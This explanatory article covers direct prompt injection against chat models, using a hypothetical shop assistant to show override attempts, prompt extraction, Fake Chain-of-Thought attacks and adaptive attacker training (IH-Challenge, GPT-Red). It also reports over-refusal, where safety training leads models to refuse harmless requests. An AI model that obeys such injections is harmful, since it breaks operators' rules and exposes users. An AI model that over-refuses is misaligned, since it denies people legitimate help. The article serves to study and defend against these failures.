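# Direct prompt injection against current chat models, and what hiding the system prompt adds

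## How a chat model receives instructions, and what an attacker can want

In direct prompt injection, a user types something into a chat to try to make a language model disregard instructions that outrank the user's own. The problem arises because many people use language models through applications built by someone else, such as a bank's help desk or a tutoring site. The company or person who builds the application, called the operator, writes instructions for the model in advance. These instructions are the system prompt, and the user usually cannot see them.

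Operators want to know how often such attempts still work and whether hiding the system prompt makes the application harder to attack. Both answers depend on what the model receives when a user sends a message.

A hypothetical kitchen equipment shop runs a support assistant on a commercial model. Its system prompt lets the assistant approve refunds of up to $50 and pass larger claims to staff. The prompt also includes an instruction to offer store credit before money, which the shop would prefer customers not to know about. A customer writes that an $80 kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back.

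### From messages to one sequence of tokens

The application sends the customer's sentence to the model in a list of messages, each with a role that records where the message came from. OpenAI (2025) defines five roles in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the operator, and user messages from the person typing. Assistant messages are the model's output, and tool messages contain the results of programs that the model can call, such as an order lookup. The application sets the role, so a customer can write anything inside a user message but cannot turn it into a developer message through the chat box.

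The names can be confusing. In the first Model Spec, OpenAI (2024) noted that the "developer" role was formerly called "system", and many people still use the older word. In its guide to Harmony, the message format of its openly downloadable gpt-oss models, OpenAI (2025) explains that the developer message is what people normally consider the system prompt. Harmony also has a separate system message for more general information, such as the model's identity, the date and how much reasoning to do. The shop's refund rule is therefore a system prompt in ordinary speech and a developer message in OpenAI's format.

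In Harmony, software turns each message into a block made up of a start marker, a header with the role, a marker that opens the content, the content, and an end marker. It joins the blocks end to end and converts them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model handles as numbers. The markers are tokens reserved for this purpose. The sequence ends with the opening of an empty assistant block, and the model produces its reply by continuing from there.

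In the shop's case, the sequence starts with OpenAI's message, followed by the refund rules, a description of the order-lookup tool, and the complaint about the kettle. The model's first output may well be a call to the tool rather than an answer. The application then runs the lookup, appends the order date, price and delivery note as a tool message, and puts the longer sequence through the model again. When the customer replies, the application sends the earlier messages again, ahead of the new one. The input to every reply therefore includes the refund rules and the rest of the hidden context, which is everything the model receives that the user does not see, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any documents the application has retrieved.

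The rule and the complaint thus reach the model as text in a single sequence. The markers show where each part came from, but the model gives one more weight than the other only because it was trained to, and that training can fail.

### Which instruction prevails

The instruction hierarchy is the ranking that determines which instructions a model should follow when they conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives the order as system, developer, user, tool. OpenAI's Model Spec places a layer of "root" rules above all four, which no message can change, and gives tool output and quoted text no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some.

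Giving tool messages the lowest rank is different from giving them no rank. Suppose the delivery note in the tool message contains a line telling the assistant to give the customer a certain phone number. If tool messages had the lowest rank, the model would comply unless someone of higher rank had ruled it out. Under the Model Spec, they have no rank, so the model should treat the line as a fact about the note and follow it only if the shop or the customer has given it reason to.

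When two messages have equal rank, the later one is meant to replace the earlier. A customer who asks for a refund and then decides on a replacement kettle should get the replacement, but the assistant should not drop the $50 limit because a customer tells it to. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the document. For the August 2026 revision, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes concerning teenagers, false premises and candor about the model's limits, but none concerning message roles.

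A user's request can conflict with a developer's instructions even if it breaks no written rule. In one example from the Model Spec, a car dealer's sales assistant has authority to offer deals on the cars in a catalog, and a user orders it to drop its instructions and sell a car for one dollar. The part of the dealer's prompt that OpenAI prints sets no minimum price, but the assistant should still refuse, because the model has to respect the evident purpose of an instruction as well as its wording. This is sensible, but it makes attacks harder to count, because someone has to judge whether the model respected the dealer's unstated wishes, whereas a test of whether it kept a password secret can be fully automated.

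### Four kinds of attack

Attacks on such an application differ in who writes the hostile text and in what that person is after.

| Attack | Who writes the text | What the writer wants | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The model disregards a higher-ranking instruction | A customer tries to get the $80 approved despite the limit |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party, in content the model reads while working | The model acts on the third party's instructions | A delivery note contains text meant to make the assistant send a customer's address elsewhere |
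| Jailbreak | The user | Help that the model's safety training tells it to refuse | Someone uses the support chat to seek help with making a weapon |
| Prompt extraction | Usually the user | The system prompt, word for word or in substance | A competitor poses as a customer to get the shop's instructions |

The victim also differs, since a direct injection targets the operator, whose rule the user wants to get around, while an indirect injection often harms a user who only asked for help with a web page or an email.

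These categories overlap because direct and indirect injection refer to an attack's route, while jailbreak and extraction refer to its goal. Guo and colleagues illustrate the hierarchy with a system message that forbids the model to reveal a PIN and a user who asks for it. The user's request is both a direct injection and an extraction of part of the prompt. They also treat a safety policy in the system prompt as a defense against jailbreaks, and a jailbreak that gets past such a policy is also a direct injection. If the refusal comes only from the model's training, the attack overrides no message in the conversation, so "jailbreak" is the better word. Extraction can also be indirect, when planted text is meant to make a model send hidden context to an outsider.

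Pasted text is harder to classify. A customer may copy a courier's email into the chat without reading to the end, where somebody has added instructions for AI assistants. This is an indirect injection because the user did not write the instructions, even though they arrive in a user message. The Model Spec gives a very similar example, an article on productivity with an added request to search the user's mail, and recommends doing the harmless part and asking about the rest.

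Published sources use "prompt injection" less consistently than the table does. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reserves the term for instructions placed in external content, which excludes the direct kind. According to SC Media, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, tied the term closely to jailbreaks in 2023 and by 2025 separated direct from indirect techniques more clearly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model family released in July 2026, makes the same distinction as the table. It classes an attempt to get around constraints from higher-priority messages as direct if it comes from a user and indirect if it comes from third-party tools.

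TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. Anyone who quotes a success rate for "prompt injection" without specifying direct or indirect could therefore be off by that factor.

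### Counting successes

Those percentages are attack success rates, which are the share of attack attempts that achieve their stated goal in a given test. OpenAI calculates its version by dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of queries to the defending model.

A rate per attempt is not the risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

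1 − (1 − p)^k

If p = 0.0005, the 0.05% above, one attempt has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 4.9% over a hundred attempts and 39% over a thousand, and reaching even odds takes about 1,400 attempts. The risk to a shop is negligible from one bored customer, but not from someone who runs a script for an afternoon.

Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can underestimate or overestimate the chance of a break. It may underestimate the chance for an adaptive attacker, who changes the next attempt in light of the model's earlier answers. It overestimates the chance when some applications are weaker than others. For example, the 0.05% could come from 2,000 test scenarios, one of which always fails while the other 1,999 never do. An attacker would break an application like the weak one on the first try, but might not break any of the others in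 a million tries. The average chance of a break within a thousand tries would still be 0.05%, not 39%. The same average could also come from applications that are all slightly weak, so it helps a good deal when testers report results by scenario. TechRepublic rightly cautions that OpenAI's percentages measure attempts across its test environments, not the probability of a breach in a live product.

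Tests also differ in their attempt budget, the number of tries an attacker gets before the test concludes that the model resisted. The model in the example above fails 0.05% of the time with a budget of one, but 39% of the time with a budget of a thousand independent tries if a single successful attack counts as a failure. OpenAI uses a stricter measure of this kind for jailbreaks, the defender's worst-case success rate, and expects results to vary more as the attacker's budget grows.

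Whether an attack succeeds also depends on how success is defined. In the shop example, a grader might count a reply that promises the $80 as a success, but the payment software determines whether any money moves. If that software rejects every refund above $50 that a member of staff has not approved, the attacker gets only a promise, which may embarrass the shop but does not lose it the money. OpenAI argues for this kind of arrangement by analogy with human support staff. Employers expect customers to mislead staff sometimes, so deterministic systems cap the refunds staff can give.

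### Hidden is not the same as secret

The shop's system prompt is hidden in the sense that the chat window does not display it, but it would be secret only if users could not recover it. People often confuse the two and feel safer than they should.

The system prompt is in the model's input whenever it writes a reply, so the model can always repeat it. Trained behavior is the main safeguard, perhaps along with a filter on the output. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should be discreet about the prompt by default. OpenAI compares the prompt to a customer-service agent's training manual, which the agent uses to answer questions but does not hand over. In one example, a store's prompt contains a rule against refunds without an in-store associate's approval and an instruction to use empathetic language with disappointed customers. The assistant may share only the refund rule. It should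 decline to recite the prompt but answer truthfully when a customer asks whether it can give refunds. Refusing to answer that question too would be over-refusal, the rejection of a legitimate request because it resembles an attack.

Users can infer a system prompt's rules from the model's behavior without seeing its text. A customer who is refunded $45 without question but referred to staff for $55 has a fair idea of the shop's refund limit. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* says that people who use an application and watch its answers will almost certainly work out many of its rules. It advises operators not to treat the prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. OpenAI concedes that, for some adversarial prompts, even a refusal may reveal privileged information.

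How much a leaked system prompt harms an operator depends on why the operator hid it. One reason is to prevent copying. If the shop spent months tuning its instructions, a rival would want them, and a close paraphrase might be as useful as the original. A single successful extraction is enough, since the shop cannot take the text back. The disclosure itself harms the shop, even if nobody attacks the assistant afterwards.

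Hiding the system prompt may also be the only protection for sensitive data in it. Suppose a developer pasted in the password to the shop's warehouse system so that the assistant could check stock. Anyone who extracts the prompt can then use the password without any further help from the model. OWASP lists API keys, database credentials and user tokens among the things operators leave in prompts, and recommends keeping them somewhere the model cannot directly access. That is the right remedy for passwords. OpenAI also mentions detailed policies on dangerous information that contain some of that information, and the remedy is harder to apply to these because the model needs the policy to follow it.

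The remaining purpose is to keep an attacker from studying the rules, and the value of hiding the prompt for this purpose is disputed. OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt includes a $5,000 daily transaction limit, and warns that knowing this could help someone get around the limit. But in the same entry, OWASP says the fundamental risk is that the application leaves such checks to the model. If the payment software enforces the shop's $50 limit, knowing the limit doesn't help a customer get the $80. The exact wording might help someone find a gap if only the model enforces the limit. How much it helps is an empirical question, measured by adversarial utility, which is the increase in a later attack's success rate that comes from having the extracted prompt.

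## IH-Challenge: training a model to rank conflicting instructions

If the shop relies on the model alone to enforce its $50 limit, the limit is only as reliable as the model's training. In 2024, OpenAI published a method for training models to rank conflicting instructions, and in March 2026 it published a tougher successor, IH-Challenge.

### The 2024 method

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that injection and extraction worked because models often gave text from users and third parties the same priority as the operator's instructions. To change this, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of compatible and conflicting instructions.

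Each compatible example split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across messages of different rank. The model being trained learned to reply as if the whole request had been in the system message. For the conflicting examples, a model wrote system prompts with rules, such as never giving legal advice, and user messages meant to break those rules. The target was the reply the model being trained would have given without seeing the user's message, or another reply that kept the rule. If there was nothing useful left to say, the target was a refusal.

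For prompt extraction, the model learned to refuse explicit requests for the system prompt but to answer basic questions about it, such as whether the model had a browser tool. Some examples protected the prompt by misleading the user about whether there was one. When a user asked what the first message of the chat contained, the target reply was that the user's question was the first message.

The largest gain in the paper was in defense against system prompt extraction, which improved by 63% compared with a model fine-tuned without these examples. The attacks came from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write system prompts and try to break each other's. An extraction counted as successful if the model's output contained more than half the words in the prompt. By that measure, the shop's assistant could reveal the instruction about store credit and still pass. The set of attacks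 was also fixed, and Wallace and colleagues expected more powerful ones to still work.

The training made the model more likely to refuse harmless messages in two tests designed to provoke this mistake. One test used harmless questions about the system prompt, and the other used harmless requests worded like jailbreaks.

In July 2024 the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reported on early outside tests by Johann Rehberger, who found that the hierarchy in OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had little effect on common injection techniques. Rehberger concluded that "system instructions are still not a security boundary".

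### What the model is supposed to learn

Guo and colleagues define the intended behavior as a procedure. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and goes through the roles from the highest rank to the lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions from the i-th role, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any reply in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

In the shop, the operator's rule removes every reply that approves more than $50. A customer's request for an answer in Spanish narrows the set further. A demand for $80 would leave no replies, so the model disregards it. If the customer asks for Spanish and $80 in one message, the formula taken literally discards both requests, because it treats everything from one role as a single set. The accompanying text gives a more sensible rule, under which the model drops only the conflicting instruction, so the assistant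 would decline the $80 in Spanish.

Reinforcement learning teaches this behavior by scoring the model's replies and making high-scoring ones more likely. It depends on accurate scores, and Guo and colleagues discuss three reasons why scores can mislead.

One problem is that a model may fail because the task is too hard, even if it knows whose instruction takes priority. For example, an attacker could turn a simple counting task into one that requires counting thousands of words. IH-Challenge therefore uses very simple rules, such as including the word "kiwi", replying in valid JSON (a standard data format) or never revealing a PIN. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) addresses the same problem by also testing system prompts with requests that don't conflict with them. Across 32 model configurations, average compliance was 96.6% without a conflict and 84.6% with one, so inability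 to follow the rules explains only a small part of the failures.

Graders are often language models themselves, and they also make mistakes. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a system message told the model to label the sentiment of a text in lower case, and a developer message told it to capitalize the label. The model correctly used lower case, but the grader scored the attack as successful. A model trained on enough scores like that would learn the wrong ranking of instructions.

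IH-Challenge grades each task with its own short Python program. A language model drafts the task, the program and some sample replies that should pass or fail. Guo and colleagues keep the task only if the program sorts the samples correctly, and then review it by hand. Grading with code makes the scores more reliable but rules out tasks that call for judgment, such as the Model Spec's car dealer example.

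The remaining problem is that a model can find a shortcut to a high score, and the obvious shortcut is to refuse.

### Why refusing everything would score well

The Python program checks only whether the reply follows the higher-ranking rule. If the rule is to keep a PIN secret, a model can get full marks by refusing every request, even though that makes it useless. IH-Challenge mixes four families of tasks so that this strategy fails.

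| Task family | What the model has to do | Would a stock refusal pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-constraint | Keep one rule, such as hiding a PIN or including a certain word | Usually, if the rule is a prohibition |
| Multi-constraint | Keep two to six such rules at once | Usually, if all of them are prohibitions |
| Input-conditioned | Find something in a message and report it in a strict format | No |
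| Anti-overrefusal | Answer a harmless request that looks forbidden | No |

The first two families are not enough, since a model could learn to add "kiwi" to its refusals. The anti-overrefusal tasks penalize refusal directly. In one of them, the system message contains a secret PIN, and the user wants a made-up four-digit number for testing software. An attacking model rewrites the request to look like a request for the PIN, while keeping its harmless meaning. The model being trained fails if it refuses.

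Guo and colleagues tested how much this family matters by training a version without it. That version was slightly more robust to attacks but worse overall. Its average robustness, the share of conflicts in which the model kept the higher-ranking rule, was 95.7%, compared with 94.1% for the full dataset. But it had a lower average score on the over-refusal tests (0.831 compared with 0.950, where higher is better) and was less helpful in safety-related conversations (0.613 compared with 0.773).

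*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests that this happens because safety training can teach a model to associate refusal with harmless cues that happen to occur in harmful requests. A model that has seen many attacks on passwords may start to refuse whenever someone mentions a password, even if the person is a customer who has forgotten their own.

### How training generates attacks

Each task has a higher-ranking instruction and an empty slot for a lower-ranking message. A second language model, the attacker, has no safety guardrails and writes a message for the slot. A tool sends the message to the current version of the model being trained, and the Python program grades the reply. The attacker gets the result, revises the message and tries again until it stops or runs out of attempts.

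The attacker's final message then goes into the training conversation. The model under training produces several replies, the program scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model toward the replies that passed. Guo and colleagues mix in some ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, to preserve the model's other abilities.

The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder because they have to work against a model that keeps improving. The attacker also receives the higher-ranking instructions at the start, so the model trains against an attacker that has already read the system prompt. This is the right assumption for an operator who doesn't want to depend on secrecy. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) later expanded this setup and trained the attacker as well.

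### Results for GPT-5 Mini

Guo and colleagues applied the method to GPT-5 Mini, a smaller model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and called the result GPT-5 Mini-R.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness in developer–user conflicts | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Robustness in system–user conflicts | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Robustness in system–developer conflicts | 0.86 | 0.86 |
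| Unsafe behavior, with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

On average, the model broke the higher-ranking rule in about one conflict in six before training and about one in seventeen after. Developer–user conflicts matter most to the shop, whose refund rule is a developer message, and failures in them fell from 17% to 5%. The test conversations came from people who had attacked earlier OpenAI models over several turns. Because these conversations differ considerably from the short, programmatically graded tasks in the training data, the gain is more convincing than a similar one on IH-Challenge's own tasks would be.

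The model didn't get any better at handling conflicts between system and developer messages, and Guo and colleagues don't explain why. This matters more to OpenAI, which writes the system messages, than to the shop, but it shows that the model did not learn one general rule about rank and apply it equally well to every kind of conflict.

The drop in unsafe behavior concerns jailbreaks. Guo and colleagues put a written safety policy in the system prompt and tested the model on difficult, safety-sensitive conversations resembling real ChatGPT use. The trained model followed the policy more reliably without becoming less helpful.

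Fixed attacks can make a model look more robust than it is, so Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people to attack the models and adapt to their replies. For each combination of model and task type, those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510. The workers succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5 Mini, averaging 33 attempts per task, and in 11.7% against GPT-5 Mini-R, despite averaging 52 attempts. The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%.

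If the attempts were independent and each had a 0.4% chance of success, at least one of 52 would succeed about 19% of the time. The actual 11.7% suggests that the successes were concentrated among certain rules or workers. That figure also probably understates how many of the rules somebody managed to break. There were only 19 task types, so different workers must often have attacked the same type across the 265 tasks in this part of the test. For an operator whose application attracts many attackers, the best attackers' success rate is more relevant than the average.

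Adding a second copy of the model to check the replies reduced the success rate to 7.1%. On the fixed benchmarks, Guo and colleagues tried several such additions, including repeating the system prompt after the user's message and having a second model rewrite the reply. But with GPT-5 Mini-R, any small gain in robustness came with a larger loss in capability, and some additions reduced both.

Guo and colleagues also reversed the rewards and trained an attacker against a frozen copy of GPT-5 Mini-R. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed throughout training, but more slowly when the checking model was present. The defense had made attacks harder to find, but many remained.

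### What the training cost

GPT-5 Mini-R kept its score of 0.83 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and improved from 0.93 to 0.94 on a 2024 mathematics competition, but its conversation got worse. The win rate in the table comes from a private set of questions meant to represent economically valuable use of ChatGPT, and the preference score measures whether users would like the style of the replies.

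Guo and colleagues call these regressions slight. OpenAI's post announcing the dataset, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), lists both drops under the heading "No capability regressions". That heading is fair for science and mathematics but hard to reconcile with a preference score that fell by 13% of its starting value. The two averages don't show what went wrong, and the model may have become curt, overcautious or slightly odd. A company that sells a chat assistant would want to know before accepting the tradeoff.

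The direct checks for over-refusal are more reassuring. Guo and colleagues took tasks from IH-Challenge and Tensor Trust and changed the higher-ranking instruction so that it no longer conflicted with the user's request, for instance by saying that the PIN was not confidential. A model that refuses any request involving a PIN fails this test. The score on the IH-Challenge tasks rose from 0.79 to 1.00, but the model had trained on very similar tasks. The Tensor Trust tasks are better evidence, and the score there went from 0.91 to 0.90. The training evidently did not work by making the model refuse everything, though neither test resembles a long conversation with an annoyed customer.

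Robustness and over-refusal don't have to rise together. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports results for 72 models given both harmful and harmless instructions for a robot. It found almost no correlation between how often a model carried out harmful instructions and how often it refused harmless ones (Spearman's ρ = −0.099, p = 0.408). Individual models varied widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 refusing 33.5% of the harmless instructions, compared with an average of 11.9%. The evidence is indirect because the study used harmful instructions rather than attempts to override an operator, but it supports testing each model for both problems.

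### A kind of conflict missing from the dataset

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, distinguish goals, which specify what to do, from constraints, which restrict how to do it. They found that IH-Challenge lacks conflicts between two goals, so they built examples that contain them. For instance, the system message might tell the model to put the user's message inside tags, while the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The model has to process the user's instruction as text instead of following it.

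Chen and colleagues trained two small open models on 9,544 such examples and measured conflict resistance, which is performance with a conflict divided by performance without one. On four benchmarks of more realistic tasks, it rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it. Adding the examples to part of an NVIDIA dataset also raised it, by 18.0 and 10.5 points. They did not try adding the examples to IH-Challenge, so the size of the gain there is unknown. They also did not test adaptive attackers.

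In a few cases, conflict resistance exceeded 100%, meaning the model did its original job better when someone was trying to interfere. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign of excessive defensiveness. Their training data contained only conflicts, and they recommend mixing in conversations without conflicts.

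## GPT-Red: OpenAI's tests of direct injection from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra

The attacking model in IH-Challenge could revise a message within a task, but its weights stayed fixed, so it carried nothing over to the next task. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, an attacking model that learns from its successes. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or an earlier version to train every production model since GPT-5.3, and also uses GPT-Red to measure how well the finished models resist direct injection.

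### How the attacker and the defenders train

OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which opposing models improve by competing with each other. GPT-Red attacked a varied group of defending models in simulated scenarios. Each scenario specified which text GPT-Red controlled and what counted as a successful attack. In one based on the kitchen shop, GPT-Red might control the customer's message and succeed if the assistant approved a refund above $50. GPT-Red would send a message, observe the reply and try again.

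GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a valid failure, and a defender earns one when it resists the attack and still completes its original task. As in IH-Challenge, a defender that refused everything would not score well. GPT-Red could also learn to fool the grader instead of the defender, so OpenAI removed ambiguous cases from its direct injection scenarios and made the grader harder to exploit.

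As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. With a fixed attacker, the defenders would eventually resist nearly all its attacks and have little left to learn from. Self-play postpones that point, but training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a usable assistant.

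After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. This made the released model more resistant to those attacks. OpenAI kept GPT-Red for internal use. The company reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities did not decline. It also tested for over-refusal, and it attributes the gains to better resistance to malicious instructions rather than to refusing more often.

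GPT-Red is a strong attacker, so a low failure rate against it is informative. It could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. In a copy of an indirect injection contest that was not part of its training, it found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also broke a working vending machine agent in OpenAI's office.

### Direct results for five models

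In OpenAI's direct test, GPT-Red can probe the model, but the final attack must fit in a single message. The test therefore doesn't cover a customer who pressures the assistant over twenty messages until it complies.

About 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a more capable model released in September, Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attempts. That implies a failure rate of about 0.01%, a fivefold improvement. Because of rounding, the actual rate could be between 0.005% and 0.015%, so the improvement might be anywhere from about threefold to tenfold. OpenAI considers the test saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for it to measure further progress.

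Later in September, OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It updated both on October 7, publishing *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) with the update, and made Sol the standard ChatGPT model for paying users and Luna the standard model for free users. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article by the journalist 鲍 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives their direct robustness as 99.99% for Sol and 99.79% for Luna.

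| Model | Direct attempts that succeeded | Indirect attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | not available | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna (October) | 0.21% | 4.20% |

GPT-6 Luna's direct failure rate is about 21 times GPT-6 Sol's and four times that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The headline figure for Astra is therefore a poor guide for an operator who chooses Luna because it is fast and cheap.

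Figures may not carry over between versions with the same name, either. OpenAI published the 0.05% figure in July. In August, it put a different version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while its coding tool Codex kept the July version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on the August versions, includes only one prompt injection test, an older one that plants instructions in connected apps. Sol scored 100% on it. OpenAI ran the report's safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most ChatGPT use happens at those settings.

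Astra is also no longer the newest model. In October, OpenAI published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, and in November it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

### Why "below 10%" and "0.05%" can both be true

An early version of GPT-Red found a class of direct injection that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought". These attacks imitate the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

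The rate of just under 10% covers only Fake Chain-of-Thought attempts, while the overall rate of 0.05% covers all of the finished GPT-Red's direct attempts in a broad set of scenarios. The two rates are consistent if Fake Chain-of-Thought attempts are a small enough share of the total. For example, if they succeeded 9% of the time, they could make up at most about one in 180 attempts (0.0005 / 0.09 ≈ 0.0056), even if every other attack failed.

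GPT-Red was trained to succeed, so it may seem odd that it would so rarely use a method that works 9% of the time. It may have abandoned the method during self-play, once the models it trained against had learned to resist it, and seldom returned to it against Sol. OpenAI may also have measured the two rates on different scenarios, with the Fake Chain-of-Thought set being harder. The method's true success rate could also be well below 10%. If it were 1%, these attacks could make up as much as 5% of GPT-Red's attempts.

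Attackers don't have to use GPT-Red's mix of methods. One who knew of an attack that worked 9% of the time would use it every time, and ten independent tries would give a 61% chance of at least one success. An operator therefore needs to know the success rate of the most effective known class of attack as well as the average.

OpenAI also reports that, on its hardest direct injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. This is a large improvement, but an operator can't work out the remaining risk from the ratio alone, because a fall from 60% to 10% would produce the same ratio as a fall from 0.3% to 0.05%.

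### What a thousand tries would do

The formula for independent attempts gives a much lower risk for Astra than it gave for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.0001, the chance that a thousand attempts all fail is 0.9999^1000, or about 0.905, so the chance of at least one success is about 9.5%.

| Model | Success per attempt | At least one in 100 tries | At least one in 1,000 tries | Tries for an even chance |
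|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna (October) | 0.21% | 19% | 88% | about 330 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 4.9% | 39% | about 1,400 |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol (October) | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | about 6,900 |

Because Astra's score is rounded, these results are approximate. The chance of at least one successful injection in a thousand tries is 4.9% if the true failure rate is 0.005%, and 14% if it is 0.015%.

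The table is useful for comparing models, but not for forecasting results in any one application, because real attempts depend on each other. An attacker who adapts may do better than the formula predicts, while one who keeps repeating an idea may do worse. If a message fails because the model recognizes the trick, the same trick in new words will probably fail too, so a thousand variations on one idea may be only slightly more likely to succeed than a handful of independent attempts.

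Automated attackers are prone to this kind of repetition. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which training on more injection attacks left AI agents easier to hijack. Zorz warns that a larger collection of attacks may contain the same attack many times. The number of attempts in a test can therefore overstate the range of attacks the tester has tried.

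OpenAI's test of dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and handle tasks such as email, shows how much it can matter whether attempts are independent. The attacks were indirect, but the statistical problem is the same for direct ones. A version of GPT-Red wrote a malicious email, observed how the agent handled it, revised the email and tried again. OpenAI ran 100 such chains, and none of the 2,638 valid attempts succeeded. If all the attempts were independent, this result would rule out a success rate above about 0.11% per attempt, with 95% confidence. But attempts within a chain are revisions of the same email. Treating each chain as a single trial supports only a much weaker conclusion, that the success rate per chain is probably below 3%.

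GPT-Red also received the context of the task, the descriptions of the agent's tools and the agent's rules for asking the user's permission. The agents' resistance in this test therefore did not depend on hiding that information from the attacker.

### Indirect attacks improved less on an outside test

Indirect injection remains the harder problem for these models. On OpenAI's own test, robustness to indirect injection rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Indirect attacks on Astra still succeeded about 21 times as often as direct ones.

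Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a separate evaluation with OpenAI. The evaluation used 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's indirect injection contests, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, averaged across scenarios, was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

These figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, which count single attempts rather than allowing 15. They can be roughly converted by assuming that attempts are independent and every scenario is equally hard. A 27.0% chance of failure over 15 attempts would then correspond to 2.1% per attempt, and 8.5% would correspond to 0.6%. By that estimate, Astra's failure rate fell about 3.5-fold on Gray Swan's attacks, compared with 18-fold on GPT-Red's.

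Some of the gap may come from differences between the scenarios, and the conversion is crude. But a gap would also be likely if part of Astra's robustness were specific to GPT-Red, whose approach OpenAI continued to use in training Astra. An operator predicting how Astra will fare against unfamiliar attackers should give more weight to the smaller improvement.

The October models did worse than Astra on indirect attacks. 鲍's figures imply failure rates of 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol and 4.20% for GPT-6 Luna. In August, TechRepublic reported a rate of 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so GPT-6 Luna would be worse than the older model if OpenAI tested both with the same attacks and reasoning settings. A stronger attacker or a lower reasoning setting could also explain the difference.

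OpenAI's older tests of indirect injection show how quickly a fixed set of attacks can stop being useful. Robustness to instructions planted in data from connected apps rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 100% for GPT-5.5. In a tougher test involving search and function calls, robustness rose from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI dropped both tests for Astra because recent models had saturated them.

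### What a test by the training attacker can show

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then used GPT-Red to test it, but calculated the attack success rates on scenarios that it had kept out of training. The low rate is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol learned something more general than the right replies to particular prompts, although it had already encountered the attacker's methods in training.

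If GPT-Red succeeds even once in 2,000 attempts, the test also proves that a weakness exists, and a different attacker may exploit it more often. A model's failure rate against one attacker doesn't put an upper limit on its failure rate against another. A person might try a line of argument that GPT-Red never explored, or spread an attack over many messages, which the direct test doesn't allow.

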